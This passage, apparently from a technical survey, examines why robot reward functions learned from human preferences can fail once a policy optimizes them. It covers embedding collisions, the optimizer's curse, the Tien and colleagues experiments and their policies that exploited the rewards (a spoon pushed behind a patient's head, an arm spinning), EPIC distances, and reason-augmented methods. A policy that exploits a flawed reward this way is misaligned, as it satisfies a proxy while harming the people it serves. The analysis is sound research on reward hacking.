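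Freezing the encoder, as Tian and colleagues did in all their simulated training runs, doesn't limit the shift in visited states either. It fixes the function from images to embeddings, so the reward function stays the same while the policy trains. This makes learning more stable and means that changes in score come from changes in the robot's behaviour, not in the encoder. But the policy and the environment still determine which images the encoder receives. Since the simulated policies never took the embedding as input, the encoder could affect the robot's path only through the reward. The frozen encoder still outputs 32 numbers for an image unlike any in the alignment data, and the transport formula still converts them into a score.

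## The argument that agreement on the training data gives no guarantee

People's answers bear directly only on the alignment data. The case for distrusting the scores that RAPL's formula gives to all other images has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People answer a finite number of queries about a finite set of videos, and engineers fit and check the encoder on that set.
2. Many encoders and reward functions agree on that set and differ elsewhere.
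3. Training the policy changes which states count, and it favours states that the learned reward overrates.
4. So agreement on the alignment data alone puts no limit on the loss in true reward.

The loss is the gap in true reward between the best policy available and the policy that training produces. The conclusion is only that perfect agreement on the training data does not guarantee a small loss, so one example of perfect agreement with a large loss proves it. Finding out how often such losses happen requires experiments.

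This argument depends heavily on the training data being finite. Suppose RAPL's encoder agreed with the owner on every triplet of possible videos, as the definition of alignment requires, and the owner supplied one perfect demonstration. A run's total reward is the negative of its distance from the demonstration, so agreement on the triplets with the demonstration as anchor would make the reward rank all runs exactly as the owner does. The highest-scoring run would be the owner's favourite. (If luck affects the outcome, the sizes of the distances matter too, because the policy has to weigh good results against bad ones.) Tian and colleagues had only 150 triplets, and they leave how best to choose the pool of videos to future work.

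### An encoder that passes every query

Take a demonstration in which the robot pushes the object around the forbidden zone, and a run that matches it except for ten frames in which the object crosses the zone. Assume that the robot can produce this run and that none of the ten images, $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$, appears anywhere in the alignment data. Let $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$ be the demonstration frames that they replace. Starting from any encoder $\phi$, define a new one:

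$$\phi'(x) = \begin{cases}\phi(y_i) & \text{if } x = x_i,\\ \phi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the alignment data the two encoders are identical, so they give the same distances, triplet answers and training loss. But under $\phi'$ the bad run's embeddings match the demonstration's frame by frame, so its transport distance is zero and it gets the highest possible total reward, even though the true reward deducts two points for each of the ten frames. This is an embedding collision, in which two situations that differ in a way that matters have the same embedding. If the reward scores each image by its distance from a successful final frame, as in the system of Zakka and colleagues, one image that collides with that frame is enough to cause this failure, provided the robot can stay in the situation the image shows.

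Nobody would deliberately train an encoder with a lookup table inside it, and RAPL's encoder could not contain one, because Tian and colleagues trained only its last layer. That layer uses 16,384 weights to combine 512 numbers from ResNet-18 into 32. If people could specify the embeddings of a few thousand varied images, that might determine every weight. But they only answer 150 questions about which of two distances is smaller, and many settings of the weights fit all 150 answers. Whichever setting training finds, a linear map from 512 numbers to 32 discards at least 480 directions, so two images whose ResNet features differ only along those directions get the same embedding. This doesn't show that the robot can reach two such images that differ in something its owner cares about, because that depends on the task.

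*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If the pipeline is sensitive only to that performance, which of these models it produces is arbitrary.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this in reward models for text. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models. The 25 were similarly accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries. At the largest of three sizes, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different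 ones more than half the time. That alone could be harmless, since several of the 16 might be about equally good, but models from other pretraining runs also scored a winning summary significantly lower than the model that had picked it did. The models' rankings diverged further as a policy was trained with one of them as its reward.

### The largest error among many candidates

Suppose a robot can choose among $n$ behaviours that are all equally good, and the learned reward of each is its true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The reward is right on average for any behaviour picked in advance. But the behaviour with the highest score is the one with the largest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula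 for the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws, accurate for $n$ from 2 to 100 million:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\big] \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942\big)^4.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's expected error is about 0.15 among 10 candidates, 0.32 among 1,000 and 0.49 among a million, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper bound for $n$ candidates, the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is 0.53 for a million.

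Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it does not depend on the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. The estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the one for $i'$, and its true value is no higher. So the overestimate for $i^*$ is at least as large as the one for $i'$, which averages zero because $i'$ doesn't depend on the estimates.

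Selecting a candidate whose reward is overestimated can still raise the true reward. If the candidates' true rewards also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the candidate with the highest learned reward among 1,000 scores about 0.73 above average. On average, 0.58 of that is true reward and 0.15 is error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, the expected overestimate is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. Errors of this kind make the learned reward exaggerate the robot's progress, but harder selection still raises the true reward on average. For training to lower the true reward, the errors have to be less regular than these.

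In a real reward model, the candidates' errors are certainly not independent. Some of this dependence helps, because an error that all candidates share, such as one from a camera that makes every scene look slightly better, does not change which one is chosen. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separated shared from individual error in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small test. Individual error made up about half of the error variance (44–60%). If half of the variance in the robot example were shared, the winner's expected error among 1,000 candidates would fall from 0.32 to 0.23. Similar behaviours also tend to share errors, so a million nearly identical runs count as far fewer than a million independent draws. The effect was still large in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 test items, the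 winner's lead over the average candidate shrank on fresh items to between 1% and 51% of its measured size. Their model, which assumes a normal distribution, also made the measured leads look too reliable where a few rewrites were catastrophic.

The harmful kind of dependence ties the error to a kind of behaviour, so the policy incurs the error on every run. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to pushing an object toward the edge of a counter. The choice is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, which could be how far to push. The true outcome rises in a straight line to 1 at $t=0.99$ and then drops to 0 at $t=1$, as if the object had fallen off. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over all values of $t$, has a mean squared error of only 0.0033, because it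 is badly wrong on just 1% of the range. But the line is highest at $t=1$, where it predicts 0.995, so a policy that follows it chooses $t=1$ and gets 0 when it could have got 1. Making the drop narrower improves the fit but does not reduce this loss.

More data would not help, since this example already has an unlimited amount. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the corresponding point about language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the model family does not contain the true reward, the reward model that fits best on the initial policy's outputs generally stops being the best fit once the policy changes. Collecting more human judgments of the initial policy's outputs does not solve this problem.

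Counting candidates is a crude picture of reinforcement learning, because a learning algorithm does not sample behaviours at random. It moves step by step toward higher scores, so it can quickly reach a broad region of inflated scores if scores rise along the way, but it might never find an isolated collision like the ten frames above. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the errors were easy to find. A simulated robot was trained on scores from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together. The model often signalled success before the task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

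### What "cannot prevent" means

Representation alignment cannot prevent policy-induced distribution shift in the literal sense, because the states a robot visits change as its policy changes, however good the encoder is. This is not a criticism of alignment, since training on the true reward also changes which states the robot visits.

The claim can also mean that alignment on the collected data does not guarantee an accurate reward in the states the policy moves to. The premises support this reading, which is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a robot.

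The argument does not imply that a policy will go wrong whenever it is optimized with an encoder aligned on a fixed data set, and the evidence is against that stronger claim. RAPL's simulated policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack a target cube that stood next to a decoy. Training on a learned visual reward stopped the arm from stacking the wrong cube in two of three arrangements but made that error much more common in the third.

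### Inductive biases, held-out tests and past successes

Engineers can fairly object that the lookup-table encoder is an artificial example. Every learning method has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to produce some of the functions that fit its data rather than others. Pretrained networks tend to produce functions that treat similar images similarly, and the transfer of RAPL's reward from one arm to another suggests that these tendencies are often useful. So training probably produces a much better encoder than the worst one that fits the data.

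A useful bias can still be wrong exactly where optimization leads. Bastani and colleagues show this with ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients. Each person has a trait $x$, positive or negative, and receives a treatment ($t=1$) or not ($t=0$). The true outcome is $bx$, with $b$ positive, so treatment makes no difference. In the historical data almost everyone was treated, which makes $x$ and $tx$ nearly indistinguishable, and ridge regression splits the coefficient evenly between them:

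$$\hat f(x,t) = \tfrac{b}{2}\,x + \tfrac{b}{2}\,t x.$$

For treated people this is correct. For an untreated person it gives $bx/2$, which is too high whenever $x$ is negative. A policy that maximises the prediction therefore withholds treatment from exactly the people for whom the model is too optimistic. The predicted benefit averages about $0.2b$ and the real benefit is zero. The model family contains the truth here, and the bias toward small coefficients is a sensible one. (If the share of untreated people stays fixed while the data grow, the error eventually disappears.)

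Training several reward models and combining their scores helps if their biases differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. The ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because all members shared some errors. Summaries still became too short when models were trained for factual accuracy, and too wordy when they were trained for summary quality.

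Turning inductive bias into a guarantee requires a limit on how quickly the rewards can change between data points. Suppose the learned reward is within $e$ of the true one on every image in the data, neither reward changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between images, and every image the robot can reach lies within distance $h$ of the data. Then the learned reward is within $e + 2Lh$ of the true one everywhere the robot can go. This guarantee does not apply to the forbidden-zone task, because its true reward drops abruptly by two points at the zone's margin, so no finite $L$ exists.

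Held-out tests are a more direct answer, since they measure errors without relying on a theory of how networks generalize. A test on fresh videos can catch an encoder that has merely memorised its training queries. But if a reward makes no mistakes on 150 independent test videos, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 2% on videos drawn the same way, and the policy may come to produce mostly videos of the kind the reward gets wrong. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that, for language models, accuracy on standard benchmarks can mislead when the current policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to a bad policy.

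An average can also hide the errors that matter, even when the test videos come from the right policy. Luo and colleagues scored the initial policy's attempts at opening a drawer. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, where chance would give 50%. More than three quarters of the failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress. These were easy to recognise, so they kept the average high.

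Scoring the new policy with a second model trained on separate data does not help either. In the ridge example, the second model splits the coefficient in the same way and so predicts the same false benefit. Bastani and colleagues tested model-based evaluation on a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could improve employment, and the estimated gains were around 60%. They also checked 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimize decisions from data and found that 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

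A held-out test supports a guarantee if people judge a fresh sample of the trained policy's own rollouts, but the test measures only that policy, not later ones. Alternatively, one can assume that no situation becomes more than $W$ times as frequent, so the average error grows by at most a factor of $W$. Ackermann and colleagues use a cap of this kind when they reweight old preference data to suit a new policy. Their method also requires that the new policy produce nothing the old one could not.

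Successful policies are better evidence than either, because they result from the whole process, including optimization. But a longer run or a stronger algorithm than RAPL's can reach different states, and past success is weak evidence about those states unless the reward is accurate there too.

The assumption that would cover every algorithm is agreement within a stated error over all reachable states. For a reward that scores states one at a time, suppose the learned reward is within $\delta$ of the true one in every state the robot can reach. Then each policy's average learned reward, $J(\pi)$, is within $\delta$ of its average true reward, $J^*(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one,

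$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi^*)+\delta\big] - \big[J(\hat\pi)-\delta\big] \le 2\delta,$$

where the last step holds because no policy has a higher learned reward than $\hat\pi$. With $\delta = 0.1$ the loss is at most 0.2 per step, however far the policy moves from the data. But one reachable collision is enough to make the bound useless. If a state inside the forbidden zone has the same embedding as a state outside it at the same distance from the goal, a single score has to stand for two true rewards that are two points apart. Then $\delta$ is at least 1, and the bound allows a loss of two points per step, which is the entire penalty for being in the zone.

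## When the reward uses the right features in the wrong way

Representation alignment should leave a policy much less to exploit if learned rewards go wrong mainly by depending on irrelevant details, such as the grain of the table. Once an encoder drops those details, the reward can depend only on things the owner cares about. Tien and colleagues tested this idea before RAPL existed, in simulated tasks where they could delete every irrelevant input by hand. This helped greatly in a reaching task, made no clear difference in a feeding task, and was not enough in a scratching task.

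The study first appeared in 2022 and was published by 2023. Its rewards took short lists of numbers as input instead of camera images, so there was no encoder to tune. It therefore can't show how often RAPL fails. But it is a good test of the hope that a good representation is enough, because a hand-picked list of relevant numbers is about as clean as a representation can be.

### Accurate rewards and failing policies

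In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in the scratching task it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues used each task's hand-written true reward to train an expert policy. They replaced between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones, which produced runs ranging from very good to very bad. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 such runs, used the true reward instead of a human judge to label the better run in each pair, and fitted a small neural network to the labels. They then trained a policy for a million steps with the network's output as its reward.

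| Task | Reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The test pairs came from 60 separate runs, so memorisation does not explain the accuracy. The failures came from the learned reward, not from weak policy training. In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher total under that reward than the successful policy, for instance 277 against 124 in feeding.

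Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward has low test error but produces a bad policy. This can happen because an irrelevant input happens to correlate with the reward, or because a pattern among relevant inputs holds in the training data but not elsewhere.

More data of the same kind helped with feeding, where success rose from 0.06 with 780 pairs to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with the full set, but success at scratching never exceeded 0.013. Labelling errors made results worse, and validation accuracy did not reflect this. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

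Tien and colleagues found an exception in a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. Forward speed was one of the inputs, so the reward model only had to learn that more of it is better. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward was roughly right and scored the expert about as high as the policy trained on it, or higher. That policy still ran poorly, but this time because of the policy training.

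### The spoon behind the head

The feeding task needs a relationship that is barely more complicated. Let $x$ be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, measured along the line from the front of the face to the back of the head, so that $x$ is negative in front of the mouth. Leaving out everything else, the true reward and the learned one are roughly

$$r^*(x) = -|x| \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x) = x.$$

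For negative $x$, the true and learned rewards are the same function. With the spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both give −0.2, and at the mouth both give 0. Both therefore rank any two runs that stay in front of the face the same way, and nearly all the training runs stayed there because a person is fed from the front. At 20 centimetres past the mouth, however, the true reward is back at −0.2 while the learned reward is +0.2, higher than the 0 it gives for delivering the food. The trained policy moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

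Tien and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by computing how the learned reward changes with each input during a run. The slope of the correct reward flips from positive to negative as the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward's slope stayed positive and almost constant.

The network took 40 numbers as input for this task, and 21 of them, such as the orientation of the patient's head, had no bearing on the true reward. Deleting those 21 did not appear to help, because the remaining 19 included the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the task is about and which no one could sensibly delete. Tien and colleagues estimated that the states visited in policy training were further from the reward's training data without the irrelevant inputs than with them (a KL divergence of 7.0 against 4.7, summed over both directions).

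A few labelled runs with the spoon behind the head would have helped. An encoder tuned on human rankings would need videos of such runs too.

### A task where deletion helped and a task where it was not enough

In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. Eight of the reward network's thirteen inputs were irrelevant, including the speeds of the two joints. In the training data, faster turning correlated very weakly with higher reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. A small weight does little harm while speeds stay in their usual range. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the weight is 0.01 and speeds in the data reach 10. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the score and rarely changes a ranking. But an arm spinning at 500 would get 5 extra points, more than it could earn by reaching the target.

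Representation alignment should prevent this kind of failure, and the experiment supports that. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed all eight irrelevant inputs, and worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in. The same reward had correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below a successful reach, so a test on ordinary failures would not have revealed the problem.

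To scratch an itch, the tool must touch the right spot, have moved at least a minimum distance since the last contact, and not press too hard. Whether more movement or more force is good therefore depends on what else is happening. The network had all the necessary inputs, including those from the previous time step, but the reward still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. In the main experiment, the policy held the tool near the itch and turned the last section of the arm in circles.

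Success rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one more input, a yes-or-no value for whether the robot had just completed a scratch. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run and so never learns a rule whose parts matter only in certain situations. Their slope plots fit this explanation, since the slopes hardly changed from moment to moment.

The scratching result is encouraging for representation alignment in one respect, because it shows how much a good high-level feature can help. But to supply such a feature, an encoder has to do more than remove clutter. RAPL's single trained layer could produce a "scratched" feature only if the fixed image network's outputs already nearly contained it.

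### A relevant feature out of sight

Deleting inputs also carries the opposite risk of deleting one that matters. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the relevant inputs from the reward network, including what happens to the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon neatly to the mouth after spilling what was on it, and its success rate was 4%. With the relevant inputs restored, success was 97%. (That is far above the 60% in the main experiment, where the reward also had every relevant input, so the feeding results vary a good deal between set-ups.)

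A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so it could carry out the behaviour without the hidden information needed to judge it. This matters for systems like RAPL, whose simulated policies received the full state while the reward depended on a 32-number embedding. A policy's good performance under the true reward is not evidence that the embedding contains enough information to compute that reward.

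Without the food, the network put more weight on its remaining inputs, including one joint angle and two motor commands that had nothing to do with the task. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) mathematically analyzes a related case, in which a robot has to infer the hidden part of the state from an imperfect model of the world. Errors in that inference add to the error of the learned reward, separately from the usual error due to having finitely many labels.

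### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If accuracy on pairs is a poor guide, one might compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure for this, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC requires no policy training and ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best.

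Scale is one such difference. Another is shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, for some function $\Phi$. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. To remove shaping, EPIC converts each reward $R$ into

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

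where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state. If one puts a shaped reward into this formula, every term with $\Phi$ cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

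Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss in true reward. Suppose that under the best policy for either reward, no transition is ever more than $K$ times as frequent as in the chosen collection. Then the loss from optimizing the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R^*\rVert\, D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert R^*\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.1, it allows a loss of 16 times the reward's typical size, while no policy could possibly lose more than 20 times its largest size. The condition on $K$ is a bigger obstacle in practice, because it also covers the policy that training has yet to produce.

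To show what happens without that coverage, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. A randomly moving agent seldom reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on the random agent's transitions and 0.00005 on the expert's. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself. In the same maze, a reward learned from preference comparisons was at most 0.1 from the true reward on all three sets of transitions, and policies trained on it scored −5.6.

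Tien and colleagues' training runs, from an expert with varying amounts of randomness, closely resemble the mixture that exposed Mirage. The mixture was still not broad enough for their rewards. They computed EPIC distances from the true reward on the reward's training data and again on the states visited during policy training:

| Learned reward | Distance on the training data | Distance on the policy's states |
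|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with some errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The order reverses in the top two pairs of rows. The larger network looks better on the training data but is worse on the states the policy visits. Its distances correspond to a correlation with the true reward of about 0.91 on the training data and about zero on the policy's states. The reversal for label errors deserves less weight because the differences, averaged over three training runs, are much smaller. With hidden inputs, the order does not reverse, and the distance on the training data is already enough to identify the bad reward. EPIC is thus a useful check for missing information, but detecting a reward that fails on the policy's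 own states requires a measurement on those states.

### A penalty that made things worse

Since bad rewards tended to lead policies away from the reward's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for this. They trained a classifier to distinguish state–action pairs in that data from those seen in policy training, used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the learned reward. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance was worse than without the penalty.

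The classifier stayed fixed while the policy trained, so it was a second learned score with its own errors. Tien and colleagues concluded that it had given the policy one more thing to exploit. They still expected other penalties to work, and this failure is not evidence against penalties with a proven bound.

### Learning from stated reasons

Newer work tries to get more information from each human answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward based only on colour fits all the answers. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, also collects a short reason for each answer, such as "the cube is larger".

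A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. An encoder $\phi$, the only part that they train, turns a run $\tau$ into a vector of the same length, and the reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the run's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

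The reward splits accordingly into $r_\parallel + r_\perp$. Training adjusts the encoder so that $r_\parallel$ alone explains the person's choice under the Bradley-Terry formula. The strict version of the method adds a penalty on the squared difference in $r_\perp$ between the two runs. A looser version only requires the difference in $r_\parallel$ to be larger than the difference in $r_\perp$, which suits data where runs differ in many ways at once. A final term keeps $r_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward.

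In a small invented example in two dimensions, $\psi = (1, 0)$ represents size and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. The run with the large red box has the vector $(2, 1)$ and the run with the small blue box has $(1, 3)$, so their rewards are 2.0 and 3.0, and the wrong run scores higher. Ordinary preference training could correct this by raising whichever coordinate of the first vector is easier to raise, which may well be colour. ReCouPLe splits each reward into a part along the reason, here size, and a remainder. The size parts are 1.2 and 0.6, already in the right order, and the remainders are 0.8 and 2.4. ReCouPLe pushes the remainders together and the size parts further apart.

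Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a red and a blue cube, where the robot has to handle the larger one. Within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours. With camera images as input, the rewards ranked these shares of the swapped pairs correctly:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
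| Each task alone, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| All four tasks, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four, reasons as an extra score | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| All four, ReCouPLe (strict version) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Before the swap, each of these rewards was at least 83% accurate. An accuracy of 5% means the reward depended almost entirely on colour and was higher for the wrong cube nearly every time. Joint training helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two.

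The gains are smaller elsewhere. With a list of numbers as input and all four tasks, ReCouPLe averaged 88% on swapped pairs, and joint training without reasons averaged 86%. On a new task, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. But ReCouPLe makes better use of additional answers. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of queries per task from 200 to 2,000 in a two-task experiment, accuracy on swapped picking rose from 73% to 91% with ReCouPLe and from 57% to 69% without reasons. Giving reasons for a quarter of the answers provided most of the benefit.

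### What the reasons leave open

The experimenters chose the colour swap, a change in the environment, because they knew which shortcut the reward might rely on. A policy in training may instead exploit something that nobody thought to swap.

The policy experiments do not fill this gap. Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to score a fixed set of recorded runs and trained policies on those recordings, a procedure called offline reinforcement learning. These policies succeeded more often than those trained on the rival rewards, and success correlated strongly (0.92) with accuracy on shifted pairs. But the reward scored only states in the recordings, so no policy could reach new states during training and collect the inflated score. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the trouble arose when policies reached such states.

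The reasons also came from a program that knew the true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give vague or mistaken reasons, and they list tests on real robots as future work.

Even a perfect reason identifies only which feature matters, not how the reward should depend on it. If someone had explained every choice in the feeding task with "the spoon is closer to the mouth", $x$ and $-|x|$ would both have fit the reason and the choice on all runs in front of the face. ReCouPLe's penalty on the remainder would not have distinguished them, because both lie along the reason. Hwang and colleagues did not test a case like this. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), an earlier method that asks people which features drove their choice, has the same problem when the comparisons cover only one side of the mouth.

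With masking, one can see the gap in the formula. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, a separate team, have a language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark each input $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or not ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds random noise to one input at a time and penalises

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state with input $j$ disturbed. This worked well for its purpose. On a real arm handing over a mug, it cut the loss in true reward by 45% compared with a reward that merely received the instruction as input, when each reward had to pick the best of a set of recorded runs. But the factor $1-m_j$ is zero for every relevant input, so the signed-distance reward would pay no penalty at all. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) pursues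 a similar invariance for language models, with response length as an example of what the reward should ignore.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses relevant features that people neglect while demonstrating. The robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. In a test with 12 participants and a real arm, demonstrations given after the robot explained which features to attend to slightly improved the learned reward, while unguided ones made it slightly worse. The signed-distance mistake cannot occur in this system because the designers supply "distance to the laptop" as a feature and the robot learns only its weight. This solution resembles the "scratched" input and requires someone to know in advance which features to write down and in what form.

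### Breaking the correlation in the data

Another approach is to change which situations the data contain. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) emphasises overlap, which roughly means that the factors behind people's choices occur in varied combinations, and warns that changing a model's architecture can only partly make up for a lack of it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) create such combinations by hand. When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup next to the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object mattered. The researchers instead replay the robot's motion unchanged and let the person move the laptop. One of their models learned from these edits that the laptop was the reason, while none learned it from corrections to the arm. The researchers made all the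 edits themselves and trained no policies, but the idea looks promising for the feeding task, because moving the patient's head forward past the spoon would produce the examples that the data lacked.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, trained policies by trial and error on their learned rewards. In several of their grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop, calm water is a sign of success, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. Their method picks the recorded runs for a person to rank next by how much the ranking would reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because fewer of the five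 training runs ended up rewarding calm water. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, and no method did well on a task that involved walking to a door. Their method can select only from existing runs, so it would help with the spoon only if some of the recorded runs had gone behind the head.

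## Whether matching demonstrations keeps the policy close to them

The rewards Tien and colleagues trained had no upper limit, so an arm that spun fast enough could score higher than one that reached its target. RAPL's reward cannot exceed zero, the score for a perfect match to a demonstration. Training on such a reward should pull the policy back toward the demonstrations. If it does, the policy ends up in situations the alignment data cover, and policy-induced shift does little harm.

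### A reward with a ceiling

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Tian and colleagues take from it the idea that the right reward makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from what the person would ideally do. With cosine distance, which lies between 0 and 2, a run's total reward lies between −2 and 0. No frame can add a positive reward, however strange the state it shows.

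Matching would also have prevented the mistake with the spoon. Suppose the embedding is just the spoon's position $x$, and the demonstration ends with the spoon at the mouth, where $x=0$. The matching reward for that final frame is $-|x|$, which is correct. The network trained on comparisons had learned $x$ instead, because the comparisons did not show where the spoon should stop.

The simulations fit this defence, since RAPL's policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward. Tian and colleagues also plotted the transport plans. With the tuned encoder, the frames of a video the owner liked matched the expert's frames one by one, in order. For a disliked video, the plan was spread evenly because no pairing of frames was much better than any other. The untuned encoders gave blurred plans for both kinds of video.

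But the ceiling applies to the learned reward, and the closeness it enforces is closeness between embeddings. To conclude that the robot's situation is also close to the demonstrated one, we need the encoder to preserve differences. Let $D$ measure how much two situations differ in ways the owner cares about, and suppose that for some $K>0$

$$c\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big) \ge K\,D(x,x')$$

for all images the robot can produce. Then a run at transport distance $\varepsilon$ from the demonstration is at most $\varepsilon/K$ away from it in the things that matter, because the same transport plan works for both distances. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $K = 0.5$, that is 0.2. An embedding collision makes the left side zero while $D$ is positive, so no such $K$ exists and the bound is gone.

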